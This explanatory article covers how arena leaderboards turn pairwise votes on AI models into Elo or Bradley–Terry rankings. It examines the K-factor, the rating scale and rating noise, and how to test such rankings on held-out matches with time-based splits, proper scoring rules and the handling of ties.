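# Held-out validation of Elo-style rankings of AI models

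## How do votes between AI models become a ranking?

An arena is a platform where people compare two AI models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The platform uses the votes to calculate a score for each model and publishes a leaderboard ordered by score. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

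Arenas borrow their scale from the Elo system, which chess has used to rate players for more than sixty years. The difference between two players' ratings gives a prediction for their next game. An analyst can therefore test the ratings by leaving some results out of the calculation, predicting them from the ratings, and measuring the error. In chess, such tests on held-out matches have helped to set the K-factor, which governs how far one result moves a rating. Whether the same procedure suits votes on AI models depends first on how arenas turn those votes into scores, which they do in two main ways.

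### From one vote to a new rating

In a match on Arena, a user enters a prompt and two randomly chosen, unnamed models answer it side by side. The user can continue the conversation before voting for one model or calling a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The research group LMSYS announced the platform on 3 May 2023 in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which analysed only votes cast before the names appeared. Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues defended the design in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), arguing that users bring fresh and varied prompts, close to real use of the models.

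At its launch the platform rated models with the Elo formulas. Suppose that model A has the rating R_A and model B the rating R_B. Before the vote, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The result lies between 0 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Two models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger one about 0.91. The vote then supplies the actual score S, which is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses. A's new rating is

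R' = R + K(S − E)

and B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. This is sequential Elo: the system processes the matches one at a time, and each prediction uses the ratings that the previous matches left behind.

On the first leaderboard, Vicuna-13B led with 1169 points, ahead of Koala-13B with 1082. This 87-point gap gives Vicuna an expected score of 0.62 against Koala. If K is 20, for illustration, a win adds 20 × (1 − 0.62), or about 7.5 points, to Vicuna's rating, which rises to 1176.5 while Koala's drops to 1074.5. A loss lowers Vicuna's rating by about 12.5 points, because that result is further from the expected score. A tie lowers it by about 2.5 points, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is below 0.62.

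The order of the matches affects the final ratings. Suppose two models both start at 1000, again with K at 20. A wins the first match, which puts A on 1010 and B on 990. B wins the second. Because B is now the slight underdog, its win moves each rating by 10.6 points, and the models finish on 999.4 and 1000.6. Each model has won once, but B ranks higher because its win came second. The blog series *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* describes a demonstration from Chatbot Arena in which processing the same real votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

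### Fitting all the votes at once

The alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one fixed strength, and the log-odds that A beats B equal A's strength minus B's. Written as a probability, with θ for strength, this is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The curve is the same as in the Elo formula, in different units, but the strengths are calculated differently. A batch fit uses the whole record of matches and picks the set of strengths that makes that record most probable. For each candidate set, the curve gives a probability for every result that occurred, and the product of these probabilities is the set's likelihood.

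If there are only two models and A won 62 of 100 matches against B, the best-fitting strengths give A a 62% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of about 85 Elo points. That gap makes the observed sequence of results about 18 times as probable as equal strengths would. With hundreds of models, the search adjusts all the strengths together, so two models that have never met can be compared through their shared opponents. At the best fit, each model's predicted results add up to its actual score. Neither the order of the matches nor K affects the fit, so the two models with one win each come out exactly level.

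*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), a post for Arena, shows that both methods nevertheless work to reduce the same loss. The Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression, which minimises log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual result shrinks. The online version of that regression takes one small step after every match, in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that match. For A's strength, the step is a constant times (S − E), which is the Elo update with K in other units.

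Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the choice between online scores and a batch fit as dependent on circumstances. Online scores never settle, because every new vote adjusts them by the same rule. They can therefore follow changes in the models or the voters, which a batch fit to all the votes would average away. If each model has one fixed strength, however, the batch fit approaches it as votes accumulate, while the online scores keep fluctuating around it.

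### Why Arena gave up sequential Elo

The first leaderboard covered 24 April to 1 May 2023 and ranked nine open models from about 4,700 votes. In the launch post, LMSYS reported that the ratings predicted the win rates in the data "relatively well". The ratings had been calculated from the same votes, so this gave no direct evidence of how well they would predict new matches.

By the end of 2023 the platform had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. On 7 December LMSYS announced that it was moving to the Bradley–Terry model, mainly because Elo ratings were unstable. The team had tried to find a K that would keep ratings steady but still let new models climb quickly, and had resorted to shuffling the matches into 1,000 different orders, running sequential Elo on each, and combining the results. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide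 because they included variation that came only from match order.

LMSYS also argued that the reasons for updating chess ratings sequentially did not apply to its own data. Chess players improve and decline, and federations have to update ratings from games all over the world. Chatbot Arena had its complete match history in one place, and most of its models did not change. But companies can alter a commercial model without changing its name, so the team began to rate dated versions separately to fit the assumption that each model's strength is fixed. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. The gap could reflect a difference between the models, a change in the users, or the lack of matches between the March version and newer rivals.

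Changing the method left average ratings very similar and the rankings almost the same. However, the comparison used Elo scores from many shuffled vote orders, and shuffling removes most of the effect of order. That effect is what would make a single chronological run differ from a batch fit, so the result is less reassuring about sequential Elo than it may seem.

Arena still ranks text models this way, with added corrections. An entry dated 12 May 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) covers votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had converted into matches. Arena found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit, so that the regression estimates the biases separately from the models' strengths. An August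 2025 entry mentions a correction for answer style, which the search leaderboard would not use for the time being.

### The K = 4 claim, and where sequential Elo remains

Arena's present calculation contains no K, so it is wrong to say that Arena uses Elo with K = 4. LMSYS's 2023 posts discuss K but don't give its value. The older description persists partly because the scores still look like chess ratings and many people still call them Elo. AI-Radar's *Chatbot Arena (Elo)*, a reference page on the benchmark, still describes each match as an update to both models' Elo scores, which was true of the platform for about seven months in 2023.

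Some projects still update ratings sequentially. One is RedTeam Arena, a related project in which players try to get models to produce target phrases. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that it uses the online method to rate the models, phrases and players together, while the Agent Arena project of the same period used the batch version. For other leaderboards, the word "Elo" is weak evidence of which method was used, since it may refer only to the 400-point scale. Readers can identify sequential Elo by an update step in the published method, with a step size called K or a learning rate.

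Leaderboards of that kind have to choose K. Arena has other choices to make: which votes to exclude, how to count ties, which biases to correct, and whether and how strongly to pull uncertain scores towards the middle. These choices could also be made by testing which options best predict held-out matches.

### The top of the table in November 2026

The most recent weekly list, for 23–29 November 2026, comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The top six models are listed below, with their reasoning settings in brackets.

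| Rank | Model | Score | Range | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 1517–1537 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Google Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 1515–1525 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Google Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 1504–1520 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Meta Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 1506–1518 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | 18,959 |
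| 6 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 45,277 |

Arena's own page of 22 November showed the same six scores. A week earlier, IT之家 had reported scores of 1527, 1520, 1513 and 1511 for the top four places, with Gemini 4 Neon third under the setting "High". The digest treats the "xHigh" version as a new entry, but the "xHigh" version has only 56 more votes than the "High" version had the week before, so it may be mostly the label that changed.

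Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon corresponds to an expected score of 0.51 under the base-10 formula from the launch post. In 1,000 matches between them, counting ties as half a win each, Carbon would score about 510 and Argon 490. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the scaling slightly differently, as the natural log-odds times 400 plus 1,000, which would make the expected score about 0.504. On either scale, a user who compared the two models once would have almost no chance of noticing the difference.

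The uncertainty in the scores is larger than Carbon's lead over Argon. If Carbon's true score were at the top of its range and Argon's at the bottom, Carbon's expected score against Argon would be 0.53. With the extremes reversed, it would be 0.49, and Argon would be the better model. Direct matches could in principle show which is better, but it takes roughly 10,000 of them before a result one percentage point from 50% is two standard errors away, and Carbon had only 4,255 votes against all opponents combined.

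Arena expresses this as a "rank spread", which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than the model's lower limit. On the rounded figures in the table, no model's range lies entirely above that of Gemini 4 Neon or Muse Wonder, so four models could be first. Muse Wonder qualifies by one point. Claude Opus 5.5 does not qualify, because the ranges of Carbon and Argon both start above the top of its own.

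Small decisions about the data can move scores by this much. In a snapshot from before Neon arrived, Arena scored the top two models at 1526 and 1522. A version of the ranking from about the same time that excluded ties scored them at 1550 and 1547. Their order stayed the same, although excluding ties removed nearly a quarter of their votes and the lead shrank from 4 points to 3.

New votes have a similar effect. On 18 November Arena showed Carbon in first place, 5 points ahead of Argon, and Neon at 1518. Four days later Carbon led by 7 points and Neon had fallen to 1512, a drop almost as large as Carbon's lead. Over a longer period, the leader has also changed. According to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September, Argon on 1 October and Carbon on 29 October.

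The top models' ratings are so close that a modest change in the calculation might reorder them. In sequential Elo, an obvious candidate is K, which sets how far each vote moves the ratings. Held-out matches offer a way to choose K by how well the resulting ratings predict votes, regardless of which model benefits, and that choice might put a different model first.

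## What do the K-factor and the rating scale control?

In sequential Elo, K sets how much a model's rating changes when a result differs from its expected score. When a model with an expected score of 0.62 wins, it gains 12 points at K = 32 but only 1.5 at K = 4. The rating scale, usually 400, sets how many points of difference correspond to a given expected score. Only the ratio of K to the rating scale affects the ranking.

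### Elo as gradient descent

For a match with expected score E and result S, the log loss is

L = −S ln E − (1 − S) ln(1 − E)

A prediction of 0.62 costs 0.48 if A wins and 0.97 if A loses. A tie costs the average of the two.

The algebra is simplest in Bradley–Terry units, where a strength θ is a rating divided by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. The slope of the expected-score curve is then E(1 − E), so the chain rule gives

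∂L/∂θ_A = −(S − E)

B's slope has the opposite sign. The small loss-reducing step that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, known as gradient descent, adds η(S − E) to A's strength and subtracts it from B's, where η is the step size. Converting back to points gives the Elo update exactly, with

η = K × ln(10)/400 ≈ K/173.7

K = 4 therefore gives a step of 0.023, and K = 32 gives a step of 0.184. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.06 to 0.23, which corresponds to K between 10 and 40.

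Vicuna led Koala by 87 points on the first Chatbot Arena leaderboard. If Vicuna wins a match at that gap, the log loss is 0.474. With K at 20, the update widens the gap to 102 points, at which the log loss for the same win would have been 0.442. A larger K would have reduced the loss on that match further, but the ratings have to predict the next match, and a large K fits them too closely to the latest result.

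The Elo update matches gradient descent exactly only for the logistic curve, as Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*. Arpad Elo's original system used a normal curve, for which the same update approximates gradient descent.

Tang and colleagues use the gradient view to explain why Elo can predict reasonably well even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Log loss is convex in the ratings, so it has no false minima. For N players and T matches, a standard theorem limits how much worse the running predictions can be, on average, than those of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight. The limit is a constant times √(N/T), and it holds even if strengths change. However, the theorem requires a step that shrinks as matches accumulate, so it does not cover a constant K. The limit is also little use when strengths change so much that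 even the best fixed ratings predict badly.

### Why only the ratio affects the order

Suppose two leaderboards process the same votes and start every model at 1000. One uses K = 32 with a scale of 400, and the other uses K = 16 with a scale of 200. The first vote moves the ratings half as far on the second leaderboard, but its scale is also half as large, so both leaderboards make the same prediction for the next match. The same is true after every later vote, so the second leaderboard ends with every model half as far from 1000, in the same order and with the same expected scores.

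Multiplying K and the scale by the same factor rescales the ratings without changing their order, as Szczecinski notes. An analyst can therefore leave the scale at 400 and tune K alone without missing any possible order. A K value is also meaningless without its scale. On the natural-log scale in the Arena post by Angelopoulos and colleagues, K = 4 is a step of 0.01, equivalent to K = 1.7 in chess. Some mathematical papers score a loss as −1 instead of 0, which halves the K needed for the same update.

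Once the ratings are final, predictions can use a different scale from the one in the update. A larger scale moves every prediction closer to 50% without changing the ranking. Szczecinski recommends estimating the prediction scale from the data, because random errors exaggerate the gaps between ratings. A player far ahead has usually been somewhat lucky as well as good. In his simulation of 30 players, the best prediction scale was 1.13 times the update scale when K averaged 20, and 1.45 times when K was 60. The adjustment reduced log loss from 0.62 to 0.60 at K = 60 and made no visible difference at K = 20.

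The correction is larger when players are close in true strength, since luck then makes up more of each rating gap. It reverses early on, when the ratings have not yet spread out from a common starting point. In a test of K, a large value may therefore score badly because its predictions are overconfident, even if its ranking is sound. Refitting the prediction scale for each K separates overconfidence from errors in the ranking.

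### Five wins, then five losses

Two models start level and play ten matches. A wins the first five and B wins the last five. A batch fit ties them, while sequential Elo puts B ahead by an amount that depends on K:

| | K = 32 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead after five wins | 134 points | 20 points |
| A's expected score at that point | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| A's lead after five losses | −50 points | −1 point |

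With K at 32, A's early wins raise its expected score, so each further win adds fewer points and the first loss subtracts more. Relative to B, A gains 134 points in the first half and loses 184 in the second. With K at 4, the expected score hardly changes, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

While K is small, this order effect grows with roughly the square of K. Each rating change is proportional to K, and so is the change in expected score that makes later matches count for more. Cutting K from 32 to 4 shrinks the effect by a factor of about 45. The 50-point deficit would be useful information if A really had become worse halfway through, but it is an error if the sequence arose by chance.

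### How much do the ratings wobble?

To estimate the size of such errors, suppose a player of fixed strength faces evenly matched opponents with accurate ratings, and the player's own rating is e points too high. The player's expected score is then too high by about e/695, so the next update removes, on average, a fraction K/695 of the error. Each win or loss also differs from an even expected score by half a point, so chance moves the rating up or down by K/2.

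The error stops growing when the correction balances the chance pushes. If v is the variance of the error, each match removes about 2Kv/695 of variance and adds K²/4. Setting these equal gives v ≈ 86.9K. The gap between two ratings contains two such errors, so its variance is twice as large and its standard deviation is

√(173.7 × K) points

The formula is an approximation for small K, but simulations support it. With K averaging 20, Szczecinski predicted a variance of 1,740 for a single rating and measured 1,762. At K = 60, the prediction was 5,220 and the measured variance was about 5,807, so the formula somewhat understates the noise when K is large.

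| K | Step η | Typical wobble in a gap (points) | Matches to correct 63% of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 13 | 695 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 26 | 174 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 42 | 69 |
| 16 | 0.092 | 53 | 43 |
| 20 | 0.115 | 59 | 35 |
| 32 | 0.184 | 75 | 22 |
| 40 | 0.230 | 83 | 17 |

Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved that with a constant K and fixed strengths, ratings settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation around the true values, and playing more matches does not remove this fluctuation. For small K, the average error is at most proportional to √K, so dividing K by four halves this bound.

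The ratings are also slightly biased. In simulations of two players, Cortez and Tossounian found that Elo overrated the stronger player and underrated the weaker one. The expected-score curve flattens as the rating gap widens, so a fluctuating gap has to be too wide on average to give the right average score. They used a very large step, equivalent to a K of about 350 in chess, to make the effect visible. It is much smaller at ordinary values. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that the predicted chance of winning the next match is unbiased even though the ratings are not, and that a player's average rating over many matches comes close to their true strength. A leaderboard could therefore keep a moderate K and publish an average of recent ratings.

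Ties and lopsided matches both depart from the assumptions in ways that matter for votes on AI models. Ties reduce the wobble in the ratings, because a tie between equally rated models leaves their ratings unchanged. If a quarter of votes are ties, the wobble is about 13% smaller. Lopsided matches leave the wobble roughly unchanged but slow the correction of errors. When two models are 400 points apart, an error takes about three times as many matches to fade as it does when they are rated equally.

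The wobble makes close rankings unreliable. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is that a player should lead by at least √(173.7 × K) points before we call that player better with about 84% confidence. At the lowest K in international chess, 10, the required lead is 42 points, but neighbours among the world's top 20 players were less than 20 points apart in March 2026. On an arena, even K = 1 would give a wobble almost twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of November 2026.

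By comparison, the noise worsens predictions only slightly. For near-even matches and fixed strengths, it adds approximately K/1,390 to the log loss, or 0.003 at K = 4 and 0.023 at K = 32. The formula implies a difference of 0.029 between K = 20 and K = 60, and in Szczecinski's simulation the losses before rescaling were 0.59 and 0.62. A test on held-out matches therefore has to detect differences in the second or third decimal place of the log loss.

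### When is a larger K worth the noise?

A small K is slow to notice real change. Suppose that before each match a player's true strength moves up or down at random, typically by q points. This drift adds q² to the error variance at every match, and the balance becomes

v ≈ 86.9K + 347q²/K

The first term is noise, which grows with K, and the second is lag, which shrinks as K grows. Their sum is smallest at K = 2q, so the best constant K is about twice the typical drift per match. This result, like the noise formula, assumes a small K, near-even matches and accurately rated opponents.

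K = 4 is the best choice when a player's strength drifts randomly by 2 points per match. Random steps partly cancel, so after 100 matches such a player would typically be 20 points from its starting strength. K = 32 would be best if the drift were 16 points per match, or about 160 points over 100 matches. That much drift is hard to imagine for a model with fixed weights, although the users and their prompts can change.

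Doubling or halving K from its best value raises the typical error by only 12%, while a value eight times too large or too small (the ratio between 32 and 4) doubles the error. Prediction tests should therefore be better at ruling out bad values of K than at choosing between neighbouring ones.

If strengths are fixed, a larger K helps only by correcting a poor starting rating, which matters less as matches accumulate. For a player who starts about 100 points from the true rating, the constant K that gives the most accurate final rating is about 12 for 100 matches, 2 for 1,000 and 0.3 for 10,000, and it approaches zero as the number of matches grows.

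An AI model's strength may change suddenly, for example when a company replaces the model behind an unchanged name. Sequential Elo closes 63% of such a jump in 695/K near-even matches, or 174 matches at K = 4. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes within about a month of reaching first place, so ratings on a busy arena would catch up quickly even at K = 4. Lag is a bigger problem where competitors seldom play. Szczecinski analysed six years of the men's football world ranking and found that most national teams' ratings had still not converged.

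### Rules that lower K with experience

Because new players need large corrections and established players need stability, chess federations vary K from player to player. FIDE, the international federation, uses three values:

- 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, and for players under 18 while their rating stays below 2300
- 20 for players who have never reached 2400
- 10, permanently, for players who have reached 2400 and played at least 30 games.

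According to one argument from chess data, a K of 24 would better predict the results of players above 2400. When two players have different K values, a match can change the total number of rating points. For example, a newcomer with K = 40 who beats a player with K = 10 gains four times as many points as the opponent loses.

US Chess, the American federation, lowers K gradually. K is roughly 800/(N + m), where N is the effective number of earlier games behind a rating and m is the number of games in the current tournament. A player with 20 effective games who enters a five-round event has a K of 32. With 75 effective games, K would be 10.

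In near-even matches, setting K to 695/n at a player's nth match makes the rating close to an equally weighted average of the player's results. A constant K gives recent results more weight than old ones. The US Chess formula is close to the equal-weight rule but gives recent games slightly more weight, so it resembles a batch fit.

Tang and colleagues used a step that shrinks over the whole dataset:

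η = √(aN/(t + b))

Here N is the number of players, t counts all matches so far, and a and b are constants. They chose the constants by log loss at 30 points in the sequence, with an extra penalty wherever the predictions did worse than a coin toss. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, the step at the end of their Chatbot Arena data (129 models and 1,493,621 matches) would equal K = 1.6. Since t counts everyone's matches, a model that joins late gets the same small step as one with years of votes. At K = 1.6, a new model would need about 430 near-even matches to cover 63% of the distance from its starting rating to its true one. Models in the dataset averaged about 23,000 matches each.

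### Glicko and TrueSkill

Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, bases the size of each rating update on how uncertain the rating is. Every player has a rating and a rating deviation, which works like a standard error. A result moves an uncertain rating much more than a well-established one. Each match also adds information, which reduces the deviation and makes the next update smaller.

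The update rules, which Tang and colleagues set out, can be converted into an equivalent K. For an even match against an opponent whose rating is known exactly, the values are approximately:

| Rating deviation before the match | Equivalent K |
|---|---|
| 350 | 350 |
| 100 | 53 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 35 | 7 |

A newcomer with a deviation of 350 would thus gain about 175 points from a first win. The opponent's uncertainty also matters, because beating someone of unknown strength is weaker evidence of skill. If the opponent's deviation is 350, Glicko multiplies the surprise by about 0.67.

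In the version that Tang and colleagues tested, the deviation can only fall. After many near-even matches, the equivalent K approaches 695/n, which is again the equal-weight rule. Glickman's full system also lets the deviation grow while a player is inactive, so that the ratings can respond to change.

TrueSkill, from 2006, follows the same principle but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. It keeps an average skill and an uncertainty for each player, and the size of an update depends on both players' uncertainties and on how surprising the result was.

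Either system would have helped LMSYS in 2023, when it was looking for one K that suited both established and new models. But both systems have their own settings to choose, such as Glicko's initial deviation, for which Tang and colleagues tried 35, 100 and 350. Those settings can also be tuned to improve predictions.

### The K values in AI papers

AI papers that use sequential Elo usually give K in a single sentence, and the three below did not choose it by testing predictions.

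The highest K is 40, used in *TextClass Benchmark* (González-Bustamante, 2024), which ranks models on how well they classify texts. González-Bustamante calls this value "relatively high" and chose it so that ratings would adjust quickly as new models arrived, but he reports no comparison with other values. He decides matches by F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, instead of by votes. The model with the higher score wins if the difference is more than 0.05, and otherwise the two draw. As long as the scores stay the same, a model that beats another once will beat it every time. Elo never predicts a certain win at any finite rating gap, so the gap between the two keeps growing with each round of matches, and a larger K makes it grow faster.

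*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used K = 32, citing an earlier evaluation by Chiang and colleagues as its only reason. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 sets of answers with different lengths and flaws, then rated each set as if it were a model. Ratings based on GPT-4's own judgements ranged from 582 to 1482, while those based on human experts' judgements ranged only from 832 to 1162. Wu and Aji took the narrower range as a sign that the experts were indecisive.

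K probably explains part of why the experts' ratings covered a narrow range. The experts judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 for each set of answers. A set that won all 33 against opponents rated 1000 would have reached only about 1290, so the experts' choices could hardly have produced a rating of 1482. K does not explain why the crowd workers' ratings covered an even narrower range, since those came from all 5,280 comparisons, and indecision is still a good explanation for that.

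Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) used K = 16 in *FaST* to compare ways of adapting a model to individual users, but gave no reason for the value. LMSYS's 2023 posts also give no reason for K = 4, which is often attributed to the early Chatbot Arena.

Two of the papers reduced the effect of K by averaging ratings over random orders of the matches. Thonet and colleagues used 25 orders, and Wu and Aji used 10,000. With many matches per model, this reduces the variation in a single rating due to match order from about 37 points to 7 in the first case, and from about 53 to less than 1 in the second. Shuffling cannot remove the uncertainty due to the limited number of judgements. It also discards the real order of the matches, so the ratings can't track change over time.

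## How is a rating system tested on matches it has not seen?

To choose K by prediction, an analyst has to keep the matches that set the ratings apart from the matches that test them. Because strengths can change, the usual method divides the matches by date:

1. Sort the matches by time and cut them into an early, a middle and a final part.
2. For each candidate K, run sequential Elo through the early part.
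3. Predict the middle part from the resulting ratings, and choose the K with the lowest loss.
4. With that K, run the ratings through the early and middle parts together, predict the final part, and report the score.

The analyst scores the final part only once, after finalizing every setting. *Comparing Predictive Performance Of Chess Ratings With The PlayerRatings Package* (Stephenson, 2012) followed this plan with chess games, using 1999–2005 as the early part, 2006 as the middle and 2007 as the final part.

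With a single cut, the choice of K depends on one period, which may be unusual. Bisberg and Cardona-Rivera (2019), in *SCOPE*, repeated the test across a season of the shooting game *Call of Duty*, played professionally. They predicted each tournament from all the tournaments before it and averaged the scores, a method known as forward chaining. They tried values of K from 1 to 50.

### Predict, score, update

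Stephenson stopped updating the ratings at the end of December and used them to predict a whole year of games. Live leaderboards keep updating, so next-match prediction is closer to how they work. The analyst goes through the matches in order, predicts each one from the current ratings, scores the prediction, and only then updates the ratings. Szczecinski points out that every match in the dataset can serve as a test, because a result affects only the ratings that come after it.

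Because each prediction uses ratings from earlier matches only, K can be chosen without a separate validation set. For *EsportsBench*, a collection of 20 datasets from competitive video games, Thorrez chose K by its next-match log loss on everything except the most recent year, and kept that year for the final score. The final year is still needed because K depends on the results of all the matches used to choose it. Tang and colleagues chose their settings on the same matches whose loss they reported. This probably gave them only a tiny advantage on their Chatbot Arena data, since they had two constants to choose and about 1.5 million votes.

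The matches have to be in the right order. The esports records have reliable dates but not times, so Thorrez predicted all the matches in each seven-day period before updating the ratings on any of them. If a match is recorded with too early a date, its result can still be used to predict matches that were played before it.

An average over the whole sequence includes the early matches, when all competitors start with the same rating and a large K helps to separate them. To find the best K for established ratings, the analyst should leave those matches out of the score.

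### Why not split at random?

Many machine learning tests set aside a random share of the data. With matches, a random split puts later results into the ratings that predict earlier ones, which can hide the prediction error caused by a change in a model. Suppose a company updates a model halfway through the year, and its average score against a rival rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A random split puts matches from both halves of the year in the data used to fit the ratings, so a batch fit predicts 0.50. Its log loss on the held-out matches is 0.693, the same as a coin toss. An analyst working in June would have known only the first half's results, predicted 0.40, and had a log loss of 0.754 for the rest of the year.

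A random split can also favour the wrong value of K. If sequential Elo runs through retained matches from January to December, it ends with December ratings, which must then predict held-out matches from as far back as January. This favours a small K, which gives old results more weight, although a leaderboard's users want to know how the models compare now.

Results can also leak through the choice of opponents. If a platform pairs competitors with similar ratings, a player who meets strong opponents in March probably won in February. The March pairings therefore contain information about the February results. To deal with this, Tang and colleagues repeated one of their tests with ratings calculated only from earlier matches.

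If the models' strengths were fixed and matches were independent, a random split would be harmless and would have the advantage of sampling every period. Splitting by date does not guarantee independence either, because the same user may vote both before and after the cutoff date.

### Four ways to score a prediction

Besides log loss, analysts commonly use three other scores. The Brier score, or squared error, is the average of (S − E)², where S is the result and E the expected score. Accuracy is the share of matches that the favourite won. F1 concerns one chosen outcome, usually a win for the competitor listed first:

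F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of such wins that the system correctly predicted, FP is the number it predicted that did not happen, and FN is the number it failed to predict.

Here are four predictions for the first-listed model:

| Match | Expected score | Result | Log loss | Squared error | Did the favourite win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Win | 0.105 | 0.010 | Yes |
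| 2 | 0.60 | Win | 0.511 | 0.160 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | Loss | 0.916 | 0.360 | No |
| 4 | 0.30 | Loss | 0.357 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Average | | | 0.472 | 0.155 | 75% |

F1 is 0.80, from two correctly predicted wins and one false prediction of a win. If the system had given the first model a win probability of 0.99 instead of 0.60 in match 3, the average log loss would rise to 1.395 and the squared error to 0.310, but accuracy would stay at 75% and F1 at 0.80. Accuracy and F1 reduce each prediction to a yes or no at the 50% line, which discards the system's confidence.

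That makes them weak tools for choosing K, since changing K usually moves a prediction by a few percentage points without changing the favourite. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, used F1 to choose K on 4.6 million online Ludo games. They tried 12 combinations of K values and experience thresholds, from a constant 30 to a K that fell from 100 to 25 as a player gained experience. F1 varied only between 0.548 and 0.554. Four combinations scored so closely that the researchers picked one of them at random.

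F1 can also depend on which competitor comes first in the data. Reversing the order of the names in all four matches above would lower F1 from 0.80 to 0.67, although the predictions would be equivalent and the other three scores would not change. In Thorrez's data for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, the winner comes first in 58% of matches, probably because volunteers tend to enter the winner's name first. Always picking the first name, without using any ratings, would give an F1 of 0.73 on this data, or 0.59 if the names were reversed.

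The Ludo results show a similar effect. In games between players rated within 30 points of each other, Maitra and colleagues' predictions were 52% accurate, but F1 was only 0.36. Their fitted formula predicted a win for the second player unless the first was rated about 14 points higher, so it probably predicted few wins for the first player in these games. Randomly swapping the two names in each match, as Tang and colleagues did before testing the Bradley–Terry model, removes any pattern in who is listed first.

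Log loss and squared error are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. They differ mainly on confident mistakes, because the squared error of one prediction cannot exceed 1, while its log loss has no upper limit. Absolute error, the distance between S and E, is not proper. If a model wins 60% of its matches, predicting 0.60 gives an average absolute error of 0.48, but predicting a certain win gives only 0.40. In Stephenson's test, Glicko had the lowest absolute error, but a variant called Sticko did better on squared error and on a rescaled log loss, which are better guides because they are proper.

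Accuracy provides a check on log loss. When the favourite loses, the system gave the winner a probability of at most 50%, so the log loss for that match is at least 0.693. Bisberg and Cardona-Rivera report a log loss of 0.094 with an accuracy of 63%. The 37% of wrong predictions alone would make the average loss at least about 0.26, so the reported figure must be a miscalculation. Their preference for K = 50 on log loss was based on that figure and has no support without it.

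### How to score a tie

Elo predicts a score and has no separate probability for a tie. If a tie is scored as S = 0.5, a tie at an expected score of 0.60 has a log loss of 0.714. Even a perfect prediction of 0.50 has a log loss of 0.693, although its squared error is zero. If 35% of matches are ties, the log loss therefore cannot fall below 0.243. Log loss can still be used to compare two K values on the same matches, but not to compare results across datasets with different shares of ties.

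Szczecinski shows that the half-point rule for ties matches a specific three-outcome model in which equally strong competitors tie half the time. That rate is too high for arena votes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three arena datasets in which 30–40% of the votes were ties. Szczecinski's remedy is to keep the Elo ratings but estimate the frequency of ties separately, from matches played before the test period.

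Accuracy needs a different rule for ties. Thorrez leaves them out because Elo never predicts one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues count a prediction as a tie when the two models' expected scores are within a set margin of each other. With a margin of 0.2, for example, that happens whenever the favourite's expected score is 0.60 or less, a rating lead of up to 70 points. They chose the margin on the first 5% of votes and tested it on the other 95%. On one of their datasets, Elo's accuracy was 44% with ties included and 61% without them, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled.

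### Calibration can improve while the order stays the same

A system is well calibrated if competitors with an expected score of 0.7 average 0.7. To check this, an analyst groups matches with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its average result. Bisberg and Cardona-Rivera instead used a single ratio, dividing the sum of the favourites' predicted chances by the number of matches the favourites won. At K = 50 the ratio was 1.445. Favourites won 63% of the time, so their average predicted chance must have been roughly 91%, which means the predictions were badly overconfident.

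Predictions can be well calibrated without being useful. If the two models in each match are listed in random order, always predicting 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which model is better.

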